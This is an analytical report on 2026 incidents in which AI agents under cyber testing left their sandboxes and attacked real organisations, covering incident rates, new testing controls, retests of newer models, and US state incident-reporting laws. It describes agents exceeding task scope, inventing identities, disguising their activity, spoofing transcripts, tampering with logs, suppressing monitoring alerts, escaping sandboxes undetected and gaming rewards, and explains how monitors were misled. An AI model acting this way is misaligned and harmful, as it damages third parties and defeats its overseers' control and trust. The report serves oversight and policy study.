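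Anthropic's four prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and UK AISI had not told agents to avoid deceiving people. Testers make their fictional companies look realistic, so an agent that comes across a real company can't tell from appearance alone that it has left the exercise. Some other signs that an agent had left the exercise were much clearer. For example, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which isn't normally part of a capture-the-flag task.

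### Why the rates are not comparable

The published counts give very different rates.

| Runs counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| UK AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2%, or about 1 in 12 |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| UK AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

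UK AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates cover different kinds of runs, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous UK AISI's tests were. Anthropic counted every run in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, across many tests and models. Most of those runs probably gave the model no reason or easy opportunity to attack an outside system. UK AISI counted runs of one challenge, which was hard and sometimes faulty, and every agent had internet access.

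The two organisations also counted different things as incidents. Anthropic counted six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. UK AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts. UK AISI's count might be close to zero under Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic's rate also depends heavily on which transcripts it includes. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts and confirmed incidents in seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because Anthropic had added many more transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to cybersecurity. It would be more useful to know what share of runs in the misconfigured environments had an incident, but Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs in those environments.

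UK AISI's figures for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are easier to compare because both models faced the same challenge. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. A gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had. The data still suggest that Mythos 5 was more likely to overstep, but its 20.9% rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in a fresh test.

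OpenAI's case doesn't fit in the table because the published reports don't give an exact number of agents. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, the 700 that joined the attack were about 1% to 3.5% of them. But the agents were coordinating, so this was closer to one large incident than to 700 separate ones.

### What testers changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. In its October update, it said it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and called this the first phase of a longer effort.

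The institute first tightened its controls on internet access. Cyber tests used to have access by default, but staff now have to justify it. The institute already had detailed network controls in its other tests and said in August that it was building them into its cyber ranges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing.

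UK AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope while the test is running. A general security system had detected the July incident, but only when an agent used Tor, three days after some of the unsanctioned behaviour had begun.

UK AISI has also changed how it designs tests. It now checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. It assumes that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, so it limits in advance what the model could do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

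Anthropic's experiments show why instructions alone are not enough. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder to interact only with systems named in the task.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A scope instruction given at the start of a long test may therefore have little effect by the time it is needed.

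Evidence that the target was real had even less effect on Mythos 5's behavior. At one decision point, such evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

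UK AISI tested an even stronger warning. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from shortly before it submitted the malicious code. They added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test, and a section telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). That is a great improvement on the runs without the explicit ban, in which it always attacked, but still far too high when real people could be affected.

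Monitors can also fail if they rely on a model's explanations. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These caught the other incidents tested but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. Anthropic also found that the ordinary cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Capability tests usually run without these classifiers, so testers need to replace that protection with controls around the model.

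Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added a deliberately faulty capture-the-flag task, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release tests. OpenAI says its safeguards for models at its Critical cyber threshold must now address unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by people, both during development and before deployment.

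In November 2026 the Australian government published guidance for organisations that test AI agents with access to tools or networks, or with reduced safeguards. *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends four main steps:

- Before a test, work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Give the agent as few permissions as possible, with credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke.
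- Rehearse an emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems.
- Fix weaknesses, and use lessons from incidents to improve later tests.

The advice on credentials applies directly to the Mythos 5 case at Anthropic, in which the model reached the internet with credentials it found during the task. The rehearsals matter because agents can do damage quickly. UK AISI contained its incident within an hour of discovering it, which is fast for a human team. But the malicious package in Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. For the most dangerous actions, testers need controls that block them automatically, because a person responding to an alert may be too late.

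### The cost in realism and time

Blocking internet access makes a test less like a real attack. A real attacker can look up documentation and download the tools they need, so an agent without access may fail because it lacks a tool rather than skill. Developers could then mistake a low score for evidence of safety. UK AISI is trying to preserve realism with detailed controls that allow some connections and block others. Testers can also install common tools in advance, though they can't predict everything a capable agent might use.

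The loss from blocking internet access is smaller in tests where agents could cheat by searching online for the solution, because blocking it makes a high score more convincing as well as making the test safer.

Clear limits on what an agent may attack do little to weaken a capability test, because an agent that breaks into a permitted target has still shown its skill. But some tests measure whether an agent respects boundaries nobody has mentioned, and stating those boundaries would make this impossible to measure. Testers should run such tests only where overstepping can't hurt anyone.

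The incidents also interrupted testing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that models had reached the internet. UK AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were on hold for about two months. During that time, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold and released the model. UK AISI did not publish Astra's results on Zero Energy, its hardest range, until 1 December, three months after the release. The pause may not have been the only reason for the delay, since building and running new ranges also takes time.

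Continuing to test in an environment that had just failed would have been hard to defend. But when UK AISI paused, the public temporarily lost one of its few independent sources of evidence on the most advanced cyber models. Evaluators could limit this loss by keeping a second, more restricted test environment ready, so that a failure in one would not stop all high-risk work.

### Retests of newer models

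Developers and UK AISI have since tested newer models on simulated versions of the incidents. The developers' results show large improvements. The table also includes a separate Anthropic test, reported by Help Net Security, that used a deliberately weakened sandbox.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident: tries to attack surrounding security systems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
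| Anthropic's simulation of a faulty capture-the-flag task: takes a severely harmful action | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox: uses outside files or credentials | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

Each row uses a different test, so the table doesn't show that Astra is better behaved than Mythos 5.2, or that Mythos 5.2 is about ten times as restrained as Mythos 5.1.

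Anthropic considers 30% a concerning rate, although Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as simulated, so such a statement is weak evidence that a model would stop if the target were real. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training may explain some of the improvement. It found that such training reduced biased reasoning, but could not identify a single cause of the original problem.

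OpenAI updated its report on Astra on 9 September, six days after publication, to clarify how the Hugging Face simulation related to the model's training. That relationship matters because a model can learn to handle one kind of situation without becoming more careful in others. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

UK AISI's results are less favourable. For example, Astra attacked supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident with Mythos 5 and six other models, starting just before the malicious code change. Six of the seven, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, frequently went ahead with the attack, even in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking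 runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

These replays probably overstate how often the newer models would start such an attack themselves, and are better evidence of whether a model will abandon a harmful plan. They began from a summary of Mythos 5's work, after it had chosen its target and prepared the malicious code. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tends to continue a course of action it has begun, and other models may do the same with a plan they inherit.

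The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. UK AISI thinks this may be partly because the model more often recognised that the test might be about its alignment. Astra recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays. UK AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic to get around this problem. It has also built a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, in which an agent working on a cybersecurity challenge can attack people or organisations unrelated to the challenge.

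Mythos 5.2 rarely left the weakened sandbox without being told to. But when UK AISI told it to escape from the weakest simulated sandbox, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A tester who relaxed containment because of the 3.1% figure would therefore be relying on the model not to try to escape, even though it can sometimes do so without setting off an alarm.

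## Reporting incidents during testing and after release

What the public learns about a failure depends first on who noticed it. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). UK AISI's security team caught the institute's agents three days after they first overstepped. In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor the two victims it had reached by the end of July noticed anything for months.

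After release, the developer is usually the one that detects misuse, because only the developer can see users' accounts and conversations. Victims may see the damage without knowing that a model was involved. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company monitors its use. Outside researchers often find weaknesses in safeguards, but they usually report them privately to the developer, so the public may learn of them late or never.

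Three American states have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. Those laws would probably have covered very little of what happened in 2026.

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it identically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

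- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

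A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

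The laws apply to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table's New York column comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The Illinois column comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
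| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
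| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Annual public summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

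The penalties are modest. In California and New York, they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but neither state's law fines them if they don't.

A report can also be very short, because it only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still not know, including how strong the sandbox was, what the prompts were, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

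Large developers must also send California summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state might learn from these summaries about problems that never become reportable incidents, but each company decides what to examine in its assessments.

Employees may also report problems. California bars developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer can therefore warn the state about something the company has no duty to report. The permitted recipients don't include outside evaluators, so this part of the law would not obviously protect the kind of communication with METR at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

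Developers that operate in Europe also come under the EU's AI Act. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to receive useful safety information well before most American authorities do. The act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under agreements, and Arnold and Llerena think the United States should seek one.

### Anthropic's timeline and the legal deadlines

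Anthropic published unusually precise dates for the first three incidents it found. The table lists them alongside the deadlines that would have applied if all three laws had been in force and the incidents had qualified under them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents | None, because nobody knew |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test | None |
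| 23 July | Anthropic began its review, found signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped its cyber tests | The 72 hours could arguably start |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified all three incidents | California's 15 days start, and so do the 72 hours if they had not already |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it had not yet reached one of them | The 72 hours end, at the latest |
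| 30 July | Anthropic published its account | None |
| 8 August | | California's 15 days end |

Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly six days after identifying them, well within California's limit. New York and Illinois law would have required a report by 27 July, the day Anthropic contacted the victims. That deadline seems achievable, since by then Anthropic knew enough to write the few sentences required.

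Almost all of the delay came before any deadline would have started. About three months passed between the first of these incidents and its discovery. Anthropic found the fourth case in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, about seven months after it happened in January. New York and Illinois make it harder for a company to gain time by putting off a formal conclusion, because their reporting periods can start once the company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. But a company that hasn't read its transcripts is under no pressure from any of the reporting deadlines.

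The bigger obstacle is SB 53's definition of an incident. Nobody died or was hurt, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. The only remaining ground is deception of the developer. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and says it found no attempt to evade oversight. But Mythos 5's written reasoning would have led one of Anthropic's newer monitors to classify everything as simulated. A regulator might ask whether this counts as a deceptive technique if the model was not trying to mislead anyone. Even if it did, the incident would also have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to report any of this.

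Other laws may have applied. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* points out that British and European data protection rules typically require a victim to notify regulators when an intruder extracts live data. It also raises possible criminal liability under computer misuse laws. Anthropic did not immediately answer The Record's questions about legal exposure, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular would say whether any victim was considering legal action.

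UK AISI's incident fits the definition even less well, although the deception was far more blatant. Mythos 5 invented identities and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but it was deceiving a software maintainer and other members of the public. The statute covers only deception of the developer. If the incident had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report it as the model's developer, even though UK AISI ran the test.

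UK AISI published its account a week after its alert. By then it had told GitHub, the software platform where most of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agent left behind and warn the users the agent had contacted.

### Why California did not count the OpenAI attack

OpenAI's incident comes closest to meeting the definition. In July, Arnold and Llerena checked it against each condition of the fourth category. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability on set tasks. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured.

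On 10 August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR reported that agents had spoofed transcripts and tampered with logs. This evidence makes the first condition much easier to satisfy, but it is less useful for deciding whether the risk of catastrophe had grown. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so evidence that emerges late could in principle create a duty to report weeks after the event.

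The definition is deliberately narrow. One amendment to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". The law requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of who counts as a frontier developer and which models count as frontier models. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to that definition will probably have to come from legislators on their own initiative.

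Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition depends on whether an incident involved deception or signalled greater danger. Often nobody can tell until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety or security. They would also require reports of model theft or loss of control, even when no harm followed.

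A wider rule would bring in many minor events. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used without compromising anything outside (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An emergency office might struggle to pick out the serious cases from hundreds of reports like these. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping the reports short and letting companies submit the less urgent ones periodically, in aggregated form. That seems workable if the agency has staff who can recognise a warning sign.

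Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the OpenAI attack. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim now. OpenAI's leadership opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### Misuse and weaknesses mostly fall outside the laws

The definition covers misuse by customers even less well than it covers accidents. A cyberattack counts towards a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, an attack on a hospital would not be reportable if a criminal directed the model through it step by step, however much damage it caused.

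Fraud would have to take more than $1 billion in a single incident, again without meaningful human oversight. A scheme would need about 30,000 victims to reach that amount if each lost about $33,000, the average loss that older Americans reported in 2024.

Biological misuse can fall into this category without such autonomy, because expert-level help with a weapon is enough. But the category requires harm to have occurred. If a developer caught a customer using its model to plan an attack and closed the account in time to prevent it, SB 53 would apparently not require the developer to tell the state. Officials would certainly want to know, and the developer might well tell the police anyway.

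A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm also isn't a critical safety incident, even if it can get a model to help with a chemical weapon. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the California office, which must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from anyone else. The researcher who reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI and got an automated reply would have had no better legal route for reporting it.

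For most misuse, the public depends on what developers choose to publish. Developers publish only cases they have detected and are willing to discuss, so a rise in published cases could mean more abuse, better detection or greater openness. Testers can still use these cases to learn what criminals ask models to do and imitate those requests in benchmarks. But the cases can't show how common a type of misuse is, and they leave out the attempts developers missed.

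### What the public knows about the reports so far

California keeps the reports confidential by exempting them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The first public summary, due in 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information.

So the most informative official statement so far is about a report the state did not require. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

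The first summary may not resolve this. If it lists no incidents, that could mean nothing met the high threshold or companies failed to report incidents that did. If it lists one or two, readers will want to know whether they involved thefts, deaths or deceptive models, but there are so few large developers that a detailed description could identify the company. A count of the events that developers considered and decided not to report would be more informative, but the law doesn't require one.

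Some of the most useful disclosures concern events that incident laws are unlikely to cover. In its August post, Anthropic said it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after the model learned to game its rewards. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Outsiders learned about these events months later, and only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

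### What METR could investigate

A company's own account of an incident leaves out anything the company didn't notice or chose not to mention. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all asked METR for an outside investigation, on different terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents | Still under discussion in August |
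| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend | Not settled in August |
| Access | Answers to seven agreed questions; no use of the main model involved | Wide-ranging, including employees, who may share confidential information | Not settled in August |

The limits on METR's investigation at OpenAI affected what it could conclude. Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the period METR examined. METR and its partner Redwood Research also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't show that OpenAI responded properly. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew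 and when.

Anthropic's terms are better on several of these points. METR can look for earlier warning signs, and eight weeks gives it time to follow up on what it finds. Staff have permission to share confidential information, which removes the kind of uncertainty behind the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. Anthropic also said in July that METR would be able to run the relevant models as part of the planned review. Preparing for the review has already led to the discovery of the fourth incident.

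It is harder to judge how freely METR can publish its findings. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, and a reader can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Anthropic has publicly supported publication without editorial control, but that doesn't show what its contract with METR allows.

Irregular, which built the tests in Anthropic's case, is running its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Irregular isn't neutral, because it was one of the two parties to the misunderstanding that left the internet connection open, but it may have records that Anthropic lacks. METR is small, and it is supposed to look into all three cases while continuing its ordinary testing.

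### California's suit against OpenAI

State prosecutors can use subpoenas instead of negotiating for access. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the break-in, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California served its own on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

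California based the suit on general laws instead of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, and that this conduct amounted to unfair or deceptive business practices and created a public nuisance. Using general laws allows the state to pursue an incident that its own emergency office had said was not reportable.

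According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times during testing. It had allegedly told the public about 27 of these cases, at most about a third.

How damaging that is depends on what the other 50 or more were. "Lost control" could describe an agent that attacked another company or one that briefly reached a website it should not have. These are also allegations, which OpenAI can contest in court. Even so, they suggest that an investigator with legal powers can learn things that voluntary disclosure and an agreed outside review did not reveal.

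The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations, so the orders and the claim on profits may matter more to the company.

OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. The company also promised to work constructively with the attorney general, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes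 after the Hugging Face hack*.

Disclosures by Anthropic, UK AISI and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread, but they aren't evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own practices.

### Openness and legal exposure

OpenAI's opponents have already used its disclosures against it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a November OpenAI research paper which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

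The suit also gives companies a reason to disclose more. California's case rests partly on the gap between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told the public, and a company that had published all 80 incidents would be harder to accuse of hiding them. But publishing them would also have given the state more evidence that the company's testing was dangerous. Companies can't be sure which effect would be larger, and that uncertainty probably makes them less likely to disclose.

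The reporting laws reduce this problem only slightly. Confidentiality keeps a report from the public and competitors, but not necessarily from prosecutors. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can also seek penalties. The duties in California's law are explicitly in addition to those under other laws, so a developer that reported an incident on time could still face a suit like the one against OpenAI.

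California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption could matter a good deal, because companies that disclose quickly will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic published within a week, missed one incident and later withdrew part of its explanation of the others. It attributed the limits of its early analysis partly to its wish to disclose promptly. If regulators punished honest errors like these, companies would wait to disclose until their lawyers were certain. The laws also let developers amend a report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full account once the danger has passed.

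The case for openness rests largely on how other testers used the information. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the three break-ins might have gone unnoticed for longer without that announcement. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, check that the task can be solved, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false.

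Victims also need the information, and sooner than the public does. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack without knowing who was behind it. When its security team tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and the team had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. The reporting rules in the three state laws require developers to notify government bodies, but not the organisation their model has broken into.
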